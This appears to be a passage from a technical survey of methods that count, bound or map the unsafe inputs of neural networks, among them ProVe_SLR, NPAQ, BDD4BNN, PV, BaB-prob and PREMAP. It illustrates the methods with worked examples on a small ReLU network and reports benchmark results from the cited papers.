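The size of the error depends on how tight the bounds are. Applying three methods to each of the 64 squares in the worked example gives the following results:

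| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 46 | 9 | 9 | 14.1% to 28.1% |
| Linear relaxation | 49 | 11 | 4 | 17.2% to 23.4% |
| Complete verifier | 49 | 12 | 3 | 18.8% to 23.4% |

Interval arithmetic cannot decide any of the six squares that touch the horizontal edge to the right of the corner at (0.625, 0.625), because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. Linear relaxation decides five of them. It is not exact on the sixth, whose lower left corner is at (0.625, 0.625), because the second ReLU changes state inside that square. Counting undecided squares as unsafe would give an unsafe rate of 28.1% with interval arithmetic, while the true rate is 21.1%.

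Further splitting removes the error. Even interval arithmetic is exact on a box containing a single point, so an incomplete method can still reach the right count on a finite grid, though it needs more boxes.

### ProVe_SLR

A few months after the first paper, *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) presented a faster exact counter called ProVe_SLR. It replaces the complete verifier with linear bounds and examines many boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

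SLR stands for *symbolic linear relaxation*. For each unit, the tool stores two linear expressions in the inputs, one below the unit's value and one above it. When the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, with range l to u, the tool uses two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the same as in CROWN, and the lower line passes through zero. The tool counts each box that the resulting bounds prove unsafe, discards each box that they prove safe, and splits the remaining boxes again.

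A counter gains more from parallel computation than an ordinary verifier because it has to settle every box, while a verifier can stop at the first counterexample. The boxes at one level of the splitting tree do not depend on each other, so ProVe_SLR gives each box its own GPU thread. It stores a level of n boxes with k inputs as an n × k × 2 table of lower and upper limits.

Memory is the main constraint. For a network with k inputs and m units in its widest layer, interval arithmetic needs 2m numbers per box and symbolic relaxation needs 2mk. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 units per layer, so interval arithmetic needs 100 numbers and symbolic relaxation needs 500. The GPU's fast memory is small, so the tool runs only a few threads per block. It also writes partial results to disk, and Marzari and colleagues give this as the main reason it still takes hours.

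They tested ProVe_SLR on seven networks and compared it with a counter that used interval arithmetic and handled one box at a time. The simpler counter ran past 24 hours on all seven. ProVe_SLR finished every time:

- Three robot navigation networks with nine inputs and two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs took between 3 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes. Their violation rates were between 20.88% and 27.98%.
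- A navigation network with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs took 5 hours 41 minutes, with a violation rate of 22.13%.
- Three ACAS Xu networks took about eight and a half hours on average.

The paper reports average time savings of about 64% on ACAS Xu and 80% on the navigation networks. These figures match a comparison with the 24-hour limit, so the real savings must be larger. The experiment changed both the bounds and the hardware, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

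The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to running time, since the nine-input networks took less time than the five-input ACAS Xu networks. This may be because, in the property that the paper prints for the nine-input networks, seven inputs vary by at most 0.05 and the other two by 0.8 each, so most of the cutting can take place along two directions.

The paper's cost estimate is misleading. It assumes 12 splits along each of five inputs, calculates 5 × 2¹² boxes, and gives a total of about 28 hours at five seconds per box. But halving each of five inputs 12 times produces 2⁶⁰ boxes. An exact count is possible only when the algorithm can classify nearly all of these in large blocks.

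When a boundary is slanted, the reported rate is exact only up to a smallest box size, which the user or the computer's number format sets. The paper treats inputs as continuous, so without this limit the run would never finish.

An exact counter can still find violations that random testing easily misses. On a network with three inputs, Marzari and colleagues tested a million random points and found no violation, while ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million random points contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30% of samples of that size contain none.

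### Turning a binarised network into logic

NPAQ, Baluta and colleagues' tool for binarised networks, translates the network and the property into a formula and passes it to a program that counts the formula's solutions.

Each unit of the network becomes a statement of the form "at least k of these literals are true", known as a *cardinality constraint*. In an example from the NPAQ paper, a unit has three inputs with weight +1 and, after simplification, outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Each input is +1 or −1, so the sum is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the condition holds exactly when at least two inputs are +1. If a weight were −1, that input's literal would be negated.

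Counting programs take formulas written as clauses, as in 3-SAT, and translating a cardinality constraint into a short list of clauses requires extra variables, which can change the number of solutions. For the constraint "x₁ and x₃ are both true", NPAQ's translation adds a variable that may take either value, so the new formula has two solutions where the original had one. NPAQ avoids this error by counting each setting of the *input* variables that occurs in a solution only once, however many settings of the extra variables go with it. Baluta and colleagues prove that their translation preserves this projected count, a property they call equi-witnessability.

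### Approximate counting by hashing

The formulas are too large for NPAQ to list all their solutions, so it estimates the number by *hashing*, dividing the solutions at random into groups of similar size and counting one group. A common method is to add random *XOR constraints*. Each one fixes whether the number of true variables in a random subset is odd or even, which removes half of the solutions on average. After enough constraints, a satisfiability solver can list the remaining solutions. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ.

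The earlier formula that is true unless x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all equal has six solutions. Requiring an odd number of true variables among all three leaves three solutions, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. Requiring an odd number among only x₁ and x₂ leaves four solutions and gives an estimate of 8, while requiring an even number leaves two and gives an estimate of 4. The program repeats the process with new constraints and combines the results, which makes a large error less likely.

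The user sets two error parameters. The tolerance ε limits the relative error, and the failure probability δ limits how often the estimate may exceed it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true count/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count

NPAQ's default values are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is one million, the estimate then lies between about 556,000 and 1.8 million with probability at least 80%.

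Hashing can give this relative guarantee because it calls a satisfiability solver. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can give the same guarantee. Rare violations are no harder to count than common ones, since the solver searches for solutions instead of relying on random draws to find one. In the NPAQ experiments, the share of inputs that satisfied the formula had no significant effect on the running time.

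Those experiments covered 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters and produced 1,056 formulas, some with about 3.5 million variables. Translation took at most a minute. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each, and most of the failures involved the deepest type of network. On three formulas, tightening the guarantee by reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made the runs about 16 times longer on average and changed the estimates by about 10% or less.

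NPAQ was most useful where the input space was too large for a program to try every input. For one of the networks that predict from 66 binary features whether a person has a high income, NPAQ estimated that changing marital status alone would raise the prediction from low to high for about 10¹⁷ inputs.

The robustness formulas were a weaker test. NPAQ used them to count the misclassified images among those made by changing up to five pixels of a 100-pixel black-and-white image. The largest set to check contains about 75 million images. A modern computer can run a small binarised network on all of them in minutes, whereas NPAQ failed to finish some of these counts in 24 hours.

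### Exact counting with decision diagrams

Another way to count the solutions of a formula is to build a *binary decision diagram*, a graph in which each node tests one variable and has one branch for true and one for false. Every path ends at a node marked with the formula's value, 1 or 0. Paths that leave the same function of the remaining variables to evaluate lead to the same node.

The diagram for "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true" needs four nodes. If x₁ is true, at least one of the other two must be true, which allows three of their four combinations. If x₁ is false, both must be true, which allows one more, for a total of four solutions. A program finds this number by working backwards through the diagram and adding the counts at the two exits of each node, so the time depends on the size of the diagram, not the number of solutions.

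*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to binarised networks. The diagram for a constraint that at least k of n literals are true needs only about k(n − k) nodes. But the tool must combine the diagrams of many units and layers, and the result can be far larger than its parts. With all possible inputs allowed, the tool took less than a second on a network with 16 inputs. A network with 36 inputs required about three hours and 153 million nodes, and the tool did not finish in eight hours on one with 64 inputs.

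Restricting the region makes exact counting much easier. For one network with 784 binary pixels, BDD4BNN took 238 seconds on average to build the diagrams for all images that differ from a given image in at most six pixels. Each such region contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ images, too many to test one by one. Other networks were harder. The tool succeeded in every case with up to four changed pixels, but in only 48 of 80 cases with up to six.

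On the cases that both tools solved, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. Its exact counts also provided a check on NPAQ's estimates. NPAQ guaranteed that an estimate would be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count with at least 80% probability, but only 89 of its 115 estimates (77%) were. Zhang and colleagues point out the shortfall, but it amounts to three cases and could easily be chance. It matters more in practice that errors at these settings can be large. For one network, NPAQ's average estimate was 875 misclassified images, while the exact average was 1,806.

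Two later projects made these methods faster. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extended the decision-diagram work in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*. They spread the construction over 39 parallel workers, which cut the time for the 36-input network from 10,947 seconds to 111. Part of the gain came from a different software library, which took only 2,412 seconds with a single worker. The analysis of the 64-input network still did not finish in eight hours.

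In 2025, Yang, Tan and colleagues returned to hashing in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Their counter handles cardinality constraints directly, which avoids the extra variables that NPAQ's translation introduces. It also produces a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. The new tools counted and certified 827 of the 960 robustness formulas from the NPAQ benchmark, compared with 41 for the previous certified counter.

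Much of that difference comes from checking the certificates, since the older counter finished 663 counts and the new one 832. The certificate proves that the program carried out the procedure correctly, but the result is still an estimate, with up to a 20% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8. The checks also exposed an error in the new solver that ordinary testing had not revealed.

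### Why the counts do not carry over

Binarising an ordinary network changes which inputs are unsafe, so an exact count for the binarised version is not a count for the original. The example network's weights are already +1 and −1, so we can binarise it by replacing each ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 if its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The output is then negative only when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, that is, when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ < x₂. These inputs fill 25% of the square, compared with 21.1% for the original, but only 14.1% of the square is unsafe for both networks.

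A fully binarised network also has binary inputs, which leaves only the four corners of the square. Of these, the original network is unsafe only at (1, 1) and the binarised one only at (0, 1). Both have a violation rate of one in four, but they share no unsafe input.

The same problem affects *quantised* networks, which store each number in a few bits instead of one. Zhang and colleagues warn that applying a verifier for real-valued networks to a quantised network can produce both false alarms and missed violations. Quantised networks also need a different translation, usually into formulas with fixed-point arithmetic, because the decision-diagram methods handle only binarised networks. Exact Boolean counts are therefore most useful when the binarised network is the one that will run, for example on a small device with little memory.

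## Certain lower and upper bounds that tighten over time

The exact counters of the previous section can run for hours before they return a number. But a counter that stops early has already proved part of the region safe and part of it unsafe, which together give an interval that must contain the violation rate. ProbabilityBounds, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, reports the lower and upper bounds of this interval after every round, and the interval never widens. The algorithm is the core of their tool PV ("probabilistic verification"), which also checks statements that combine several probabilities.

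### Two running totals

ProbabilityBounds keeps a list of undecided boxes and two totals: the probability of all boxes proved safe so far, and the probability of all boxes proved unsafe. At the start the whole region is undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a batch of undecided boxes, starting with those that hold the most probability.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output on each of them.
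3. Remove every box that the bounds decide, and add its probability to the safe or the unsafe total.
4. Cut each remaining box in the batch in two and put the halves back on the list.

The unsafe total is a lower bound on the violation rate, and one minus the safe total is an upper bound. The gap between them is the probability of the undecided boxes.

In the example network, bounds over the whole unit square prove it neither safe nor unsafe, so suppose the algorithm cuts it into four equal squares. In the lower left square, h₁ is always 0, so y is at least 0.25 and both methods prove the square safe. Linear relaxation also proves the lower right square safe, but interval arithmetic does not, as the first section showed. Each upper square contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so no method can prove either one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The resulting bounds on the violation rate are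 [0, 0.5] with linear relaxation and [0, 0.75] with interval arithmetic.

Next, the algorithm cuts each upper square into four. Linear relaxation proves three of the eight pieces safe and the top right one unsafe, which narrows the interval to between 1/16 and 5/16, or 6.3% and 31.3%. The piece to its left is unsafe except at a single point, where y equals 0. That piece is still undecided because the algorithm counts a box as unsafe only if the upper bound on y is strictly below 0. Interval arithmetic has now proved the lower half safe too, and its upper bound is also 31.3%. Its lower bound is still 0 because it has not yet proved any box unsafe.

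The true rate is 21.1%. A user who only needs to know whether it is below 40% can stop here.

### Choosing where to cut

Picking the most probable boxes first makes sense because deciding them would move the bounds furthest. The algorithm must also choose which input to cut, and the simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues used the BaBSB rule, which tries a cut along each input, bounds the two halves with fast interval arithmetic, and keeps the cut that brings one of the halves closest to a decision.

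Inputs can be unbounded. The algorithm splits the range of such an input at zero, then cuts the outer parts at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on from zero, until the remaining outer parts have too little probability to matter. For a categorical input, such as marital status, one branch fixes the input to one category and the other excludes that category.

### Why the bounds hold, and when they meet

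The interval is always valid if the output bounds are correct. In that case, every box in the safe total contains only safe inputs, and every box in the unsafe total contains only unsafe ones. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. The unsafe total therefore cannot exceed the violation rate, and the safe total cannot exceed the safe rate. This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks or cuts boxes, so a poor choice can slow the algorithm but cannot make the interval invalid.

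Whether the two bounds converge to the true rate does depend on those choices. Boetius and colleagues prove convergence under three conditions.

First, the output bounds must converge to the true output as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both meet this condition, although CROWN's bounds can get looser when a box gets smaller. For a single ReLU with inputs z from −3 to 2, CROWN uses the constant 0 as its lower line, but for inputs from −1 to 2 it uses the line z, whose lowest value is −1. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN still converges by showing that its bounds always lie inside a looser set of bounds that does shrink steadily.

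Second, the algorithm must not neglect any box with positive probability, or any input within it, forever. Picking the most probable boxes and cutting the longest edge satisfies this. BaBSB alone does not satisfy the condition used in the proof, but it does if every k-th cut splits the longest edge instead. This mixed rule was about as fast in practice.

Third, the inputs where the output is exactly 0 must together have zero probability, because otherwise some boxes could stay undecided at every size. For example, if two ReLUs compute the same value h and the network outputs h − h, the output is always 0 and every input is safe. But on a box where h varies by w, interval arithmetic gives the range [−w, w], which leaves the box undecided however small w becomes.

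The bounds converge, but not necessarily quickly. By the estimate in the previous section, halving the gap between them doubles the number of undecided boxes for a network with two inputs and multiplies it by 16 for a network with five.

Calling the bounds "certain" also assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that a practical tool must allow for floating-point error when it computes probabilities. They do not account for this error, but say their approach could be extended to do so.

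### Inputs that are not evenly spread

The algorithm does not require evenly spread inputs. The distribution affects only the probability of each box, and the proofs that boxes are safe or unsafe stay the same. If x₂ has the density 2x₂ from the first section, the same boxes bound the unsafe rate between 10.9% and 48.4% instead of 6.3% and 31.3%, and the true rate is 35.2%.

The bounds remain certain as long as the probability of every box has an exact formula. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. Exact formulas also exist for mixtures of such distributions and for Bayesian networks, which describe each variable's distribution given the values of a few others.

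Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, but an extra layer solves the problem. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let

x₁ = u₁,  x₂ = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂

Then x₁ and x₂ are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. These equations are linear, so we can add them to the network as a new first layer and treat u₁ and u₂ as the inputs. The algorithm then works with boxes in u₁ and u₂, whose probabilities are easy to compute. The same method works for any multivariate Gaussian.

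When the region is a polytope instead of a box, the algorithm encloses it in a box. It then bounds the probability that an input is both in the polytope and unsafe, and divides by the probability that an input is in the polytope.

PV handles ratios like this one by combining the bounds on each part. Its main example is *demographic parity*, a fairness rule that compares how often a network decides in favour of a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. A common requirement is that the first rate be at least 0.8 times the second. If the rates lie in [0.30, 0.34] and [0.36, 0.40], the ratio could be from 0.75 to 0.94, so PV continues to refine the bounds on both rates. Once the intervals narrow to [0.31, 0.33] and [0.36, 0.38], the ratio is at least 0.81 and the requirement is met.

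### How PV performed

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a ten-year-old desktop computer with four cores and no graphics processor. They first compared it with FairSquare, a 2017 tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues that also adds up the probabilities of boxes but finds them with a much slower logical solver. The benchmark tests whether three tiny networks, with two or three numerical inputs and one or two hidden units, treat men and women fairly when predicting high incomes. PV solved all 18 problems, while FairSquare exceeded the 15-minute time limit on four. On the 14 that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

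The input distribution can change both PV's answer and its running time. The benchmark's distributions allow impossible values, such as negative ages, and PV found every network fair under them. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges in a follow-up test, three of the 18 answers changed from fair to unfair. A fourth problem, which PV had solved in 56 seconds, was still unsolved after 15 minutes, apparently because more of the probability now lay near an intricate part of the boundary.

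The second comparison was with SpaceScanner, a 2020 tool by Converse and colleagues that divides the inputs into polytopes. The task was to bound how often an ACAS Xu network gives each of its five advisories when its inputs vary slightly around a reference point. PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with the 33 minutes that Converse and colleagues reported for SpaceScanner on a more powerful machine. The reference points were different because the training data is not public. These problems were much easier than φ2 because only two of the five inputs varied, which made the boundary a curve in a plane. For φ2, PV needed an hour to bring its bounds within 0.7 percentage points of each other on three networks.

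To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a harder fairness benchmark from US census data, MiniACSIncome. It has eight versions, each with a network of ten hidden units that uses one to eight facts about a person to predict whether their income exceeds $50,000. The number of possible inputs rises from 2 with one fact to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. PV solved seven of the eight versions in under 30 minutes each but did not finish the largest within an hour. Checking every input was faster than PV with up to three facts and slower with more.

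Network size had little effect on PV's running time. With four facts, PV took about as long on a layer of 10,000 units as on one of ten. However, the larger networks were no better at predicting income, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated. Boetius and colleagues say that a proper test needs data on which larger networks perform better.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

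Cutting the input space into boxes is infeasible with hundreds of inputs, since cutting the range of each of 784 pixels once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the states of ReLUs, as some ordinary verifiers do.

They start from the fact that a linear bound contains more information than its lowest value. On the whole unit square, CROWN gives y ≥ 0.25 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) for the example network. The lowest value of this bound is −0.75, which is too low to prove the whole square safe. But the bound is at least 0 wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, which proves 12.5% of the square safe without splitting. PROVEN, a 2019 tool by Weng and colleagues, does only this step. It is very fast but cannot improve an inconclusive answer.

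BaB-prob improves the answer by splitting on a ReLU that could be active or inactive. Take h₁ in the example:

- Where x₁ + x₂ < 1, h₁ is 0 and every input is safe.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. Only h₂ still needs relaxing, and the bounds become 1.25 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.75 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂.

After one split, the lower bound is negative on 28.1% of the square and the upper bound is negative on 4.2%, so the violation rate lies between 4.2% and 28.1%. Splitting the second case on h₂ leaves nothing to relax, and both bounds on the rate become exactly 27/128. This takes three pieces, whereas no finite number of boxes can give the exact rate.

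Since a network has finitely many ReLUs, this process always ends, and Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete. The number of pieces can still double with each ReLU. In deeper networks, the condition that a later ReLU is active is not linear in the inputs until the earlier ones are fixed, so the tool must relax that condition too. One version of BaB-prob avoids this by splitting on the earliest undecided layer first. Another picks the ReLU expected to tighten the output bound most, provided the relaxed condition is accurate enough. The first worked better on fully connected networks, and the second on convolutional networks, where it sometimes needed about a hundredth as many splits.

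However, the pieces are polytopes, whose probabilities are hard to compute exactly when there are many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their bounds are therefore not certain, although the soundness proof would make them certain if the probabilities were exact. They calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the answers, but this calculation uses estimates in place of the unknown true probabilities and does not account for the tool running until the confidence is high enough. Plain sampling of the network also gives a statistical guarantee, and Wang and Tsiotras used it to produce the reference answers for their smallest test networks.

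The experiments are still useful for comparing how well the two ways of splitting scale. The task in each problem was to decide within two minutes whether a network keeps its correct answer with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems solved on some benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, using the better of the two BaB-prob versions for each benchmark.

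| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob | PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.2% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |
| safenlp | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% | 35.3% |
| relusplitter (digit images) | 784 | 18.8% | 100% | 18.8% |
| cifar100 (colour photographs) | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |

PV did best on two of the three benchmarks with few inputs, and BaB-prob did best on every benchmark with 30 or more inputs. On the colour photographs, PROVEN solved 49% of the problems without any splitting, so most of BaB-prob's successes there needed little. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PV, because it is designed to bound many boxes at once and Wang and Tsiotras gave it batches of only four or eight on a powerful graphics processor.

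### Cutting along the boundary

Choosing better places to cut can also reduce the number of boxes. PV always cuts a continuous input with a finite range in half, regardless of where the boundary lies. If the boundary has an edge at x₂ = 0.63, a single cut there would match it exactly, which repeated halving would never do.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to find such cuts. For each undecided box, its tool runs the network on a set of sample points. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it draws more and tends to keep those whose output is close to the safety threshold. It then fits a *regression tree*, a statistical model that divides a box by a sequence of cuts so that the points in each part have similar values. The tool checks each of the resulting smaller boxes with CROWN.

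The samples only guide where to cut. CROWN must still prove each box safe or unsafe, so the bounds are as certain as PV's. Li and colleagues call the boxes "probabilistic hulls" because they line up with the axes of a Gaussian input distribution, which has the same effect as the extra linear layer described above.

Their main comparison is with ProbStar, a 2023 tool by Tran and colleagues that pushes sets of inputs forward through the network. ProbStar divides a set whenever a ReLU could be either active or inactive, and keeps track of the probability of each part. This follows slanted boundaries well but works only for ReLU networks. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the regression-tree tool was faster every time, taking between 47 and 386 seconds compared with 145 to 747. It also left smaller gaps, between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points compared with 4.6 to 12.0. (Li and colleagues describe the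 property differently from φ2, so these results are not comparable with violation rates for φ2.)

ProbStar did, however, prove more of the inputs *unsafe* than the regression-tree tool on eight of the nine networks, and neither tool proved any unsafe on the ninth. For the first network, the regression-tree tool bounds the violation rate between 0% and 1.5%, and ProbStar bounds it between 0.3% and 6.6%. Both intervals are certain, so the true rate must lie in their overlap, between 0.3% and 1.5%. Such bounds from different tools can always be combined this way.

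Li and colleagues also tested a basic form of branch and bound that halves the longest edge. It failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. It produced bounds when a smooth activation function replaced ReLU in these networks, but the regression-tree tool was faster and left a smaller gap in all nine cases. In one case, the regression-tree tool left a gap of 6.8 points after 20 minutes, while branch and bound left 22.6 points after 30. These results don't show that regression trees would beat PV, which uses the BaBSB rule to choose cuts more carefully. Li and colleagues also tuned their own tool by trying 250 combinations of settings on one of the nine test networks.

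The remaining gaps are large partly because of when the tool stopped. Li and colleagues prove that it can bring the total undecided probability below any chosen limit, but in the experiments it stopped once no single undecided box exceeded the limit. Thousands of tiny boxes can add up to several percentage points. The problem gets worse with more inputs. On rocket-landing control networks with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. ProbStar's gaps on the same problems were larger, between 36 and 83 points.

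### When the input distribution is uncertain

All of these tools assume that the user knows the exact distribution of the inputs. This includes how the inputs vary together, because the violation rate depends on that as well as on how each input varies on its own. In the example network, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the violation rate is 21.1%. If they have the same individual distributions but are always equal, an input is unsafe whenever both exceed 0.625, so the rate is 37.5%. If they instead always add up to 1, h₁ is always 0 and the rate is 0%.

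*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) propagates this uncertainty through the network along with the inputs. An *interval belief structure* describes a single input as a list of ranges, each with a lowest and a highest possible probability. A *copula* is a function that describes how several variables depend on each other, separately from each variable's own distribution. An *imprecise copula* gives lower and upper bounds on that function.

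The method combines the two to bound the probability of each box. If x₁ and x₂ are each spread evenly, the upper right quarter of the square has a probability of 25% when they are independent, but anywhere from 0% to 50% when their dependence is unknown. The method carries such bounds through each linear step and each activation function, and the final bounds hold for every distribution that fits the description. Running a tool longer cannot make the bounds narrower than the user's knowledge allows. For the example network with evenly spread inputs and unknown dependence, the narrowest valid interval is 0% to 37.5%.

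## Describing the regions with polytopes

The tools in the previous section locate safe and unsafe inputs to bound the violation rate, but they report only the total probability. Preimage computation returns the regions themselves, usually as a list of polytopes. An *under-approximation* lies inside the true set, so every input in it has the claimed label. An *over-approximation* contains the whole true set and usually some other inputs.

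### Exact preimages

In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), Matoba and Fleuret computed the set exactly by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Going back through a linear layer turns one polytope into another, because substituting the layer's formula into a list of linear inequalities gives another such list. A ReLU layer needs a separate polytope for each combination of active and inactive units, because the layer is linear only when that combination is fixed.

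In the example network, an input is unsafe when h₁ − h₂ > 0.25. Going back through the two ReLUs gives four cases:

- Both active: x₁ + x₂ − 1 − (x₁ − x₂) > 0.25, which simplifies to x₂ > 0.625, with x₁ ≥ x₂.
- Only h₁ active: x₁ + x₂ > 1.25, with x₁ ≤ x₂.
- Only h₂ active: −h₂ > 0.25, which is impossible.
- Neither active: 0 > 0.25, which is impossible.

The two possible cases are the triangles from the first section.

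A layer of n ReLUs can split one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, and each piece can split again at the layer before. Most of the pieces are usually empty, as two of the four are here. But a method that works backwards may not detect this until late, because a piece can satisfy every condition on a hidden layer even if no input produces any of the values in it.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted exact sets to follow an aircraft through a whole encounter. Earlier work divided the possible positions into cells and, wherever a cell straddled a decision boundary, had to assume that the network might give either advisory. Matoba and Fleuret found that with 200 divisions along each of three inputs, at least 1% of the cells straddled a boundary. The resulting errors can build up from one time step to the next.

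The exact method is slow even on tiny networks. *PREMAP* compared it with approximate methods and found that it took 53 minutes on average for a car-parking network with two inputs and 20 hidden units. For an aircraft network with 21 hidden units, it took 106 minutes and produced 131 polytopes. It could not handle control networks with 128 hidden units.

### Bounding the set from outside

INVPROP, the method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, encloses the target set in half-spaces, each containing everything on one side of a flat boundary. To find one for the example network, we can look for a lower bound on x₂ over the unsafe inputs. Since y is negative for these inputs, x₂ ≥ x₂ + γy for any γ ≥ 0. Bound propagation can find a lower bound on x₂ + γy over the whole square, and x₂ must also satisfy that bound for every unsafe input.

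This requires a lower bound on y. For an undecided ReLU, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so on the unit square

y ≥ 0.25 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂)

With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the right-hand side becomes x₂ + 0.25 − x₂ = 0.25, so no unsafe input has x₂ below 0.25. This bound is correct but loose, since the true limit is 0.625.

INVPROP improves the limit by also narrowing the ranges inside the network. As the first section showed, an unsafe input must have h₁ > 0.25, but a linear relaxation needs several rounds to use this fully. Let z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 be the input of h₁, which ranges from −1 to 1. The relaxation's upper line over this range is h₁ ≤ 0.5(z + 1), so h₁ > 0.25 implies only that z > −0.5. Redrawing the line over the smaller range gives z > −0.125, and the next round gives z > 0.156. The ReLU must now be active, so it needs no relaxation, and the fourth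 round gives z > 0.25, or x₁ + x₂ > 1.25. With h₁ known exactly and α = 1, the bound on y becomes 1.25 − 2x₂, which gives x₂ > 0.625. Together, these two half-spaces describe the unsafe set exactly.

Repeated tightening matters even more in deeper networks. In one test, *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* traced a controlled system ten steps back from an obstacle, and tightening reduced the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude. The final set took 18 seconds to compute and was 1.46 times as large as the true one, whereas an earlier method took 43 seconds and returned a set about 4,000 times as large as the true one.

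A polytope can describe the unsafe set in the example exactly, because that set is convex. An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, so it cannot exactly match a set with dents or separate parts. For a network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, INVPROP's single polytope was 4.39 times as large as the true set. Dividing the input square into quarters and bounding each one separately reduced this ratio to 1.14. Without the division, even a much slower exact optimiser only reached 1.47.

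In INVPROP, the range of each unit depends on the layers after it as well as those before it. The main drawback is that refining every layer takes time quadratic in the depth, while ordinary bound propagation takes linear time. The number of half-spaces is also a problem when there are many inputs, and a box (two half-spaces per input) is then often the only practical shape.

### Bounding the set from inside

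Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, used linear bounds in the opposite direction. As with BaB-prob in the previous section, every input where a linear lower bound on y is at least 0 is safe. Within a box, these inputs form a polytope. If the rule has several conditions, such as that one advisory must score higher than four others, each condition adds a half-space, and the polytope is the intersection of these half-spaces with the box.

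The slope α affects how large this polytope is. On the whole unit square, the bound above gives:

| Slope α | Lowest value of the bound | Share of the square proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 25.0% |
| 1 | −1.25 | 33.3% |

Setting α = 1 gives the largest polytope, x₂ ≤ 1/6 + x₁/3. Changing α tilts the bound without altering its average over the square. At α = 1, the bound is lower at one corner but is at least 0 over a larger area. An ordinary verifier is designed to raise the bound's lowest value, which would give no reason to choose α = 1.

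An upper bound on y gives polytopes of unsafe inputs in the same way. In the upper right quarter of the square, h₁ is always active and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, so

y ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

Every input in that quarter with x₁ + 3x₂ > 3 is therefore unsafe. These inputs form a polytope that covers 12.5% of the square and contains 59% of the unsafe inputs.

### PREMAP step by step

One polytope is rarely enough, so *PREMAP* combines this construction with branch and bound:

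1. **Bound.** Compute one polytope for each region, starting with the whole box.
2. **Optimise.** Adjust the slopes to make the polytope larger. PREMAP draws random points in the region and would ideally maximise the number inside the polytope. That number changes in jumps, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score that also rewards points for being nearly inside, and improves the score by gradient descent.
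3. **Choose a region.** Estimate from the samples how much of the target set each polytope misses, and pick the region where the missing volume is largest.
4. **Split.** Divide that region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs that activate a chosen ReLU from those that don't. Then bound both parts again.
5. **Stop.** Return all the polytopes once their estimated coverage reaches a target, such as 90%, or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

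The user can stop the process at any time and still have a valid under-approximation. The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes can be added.

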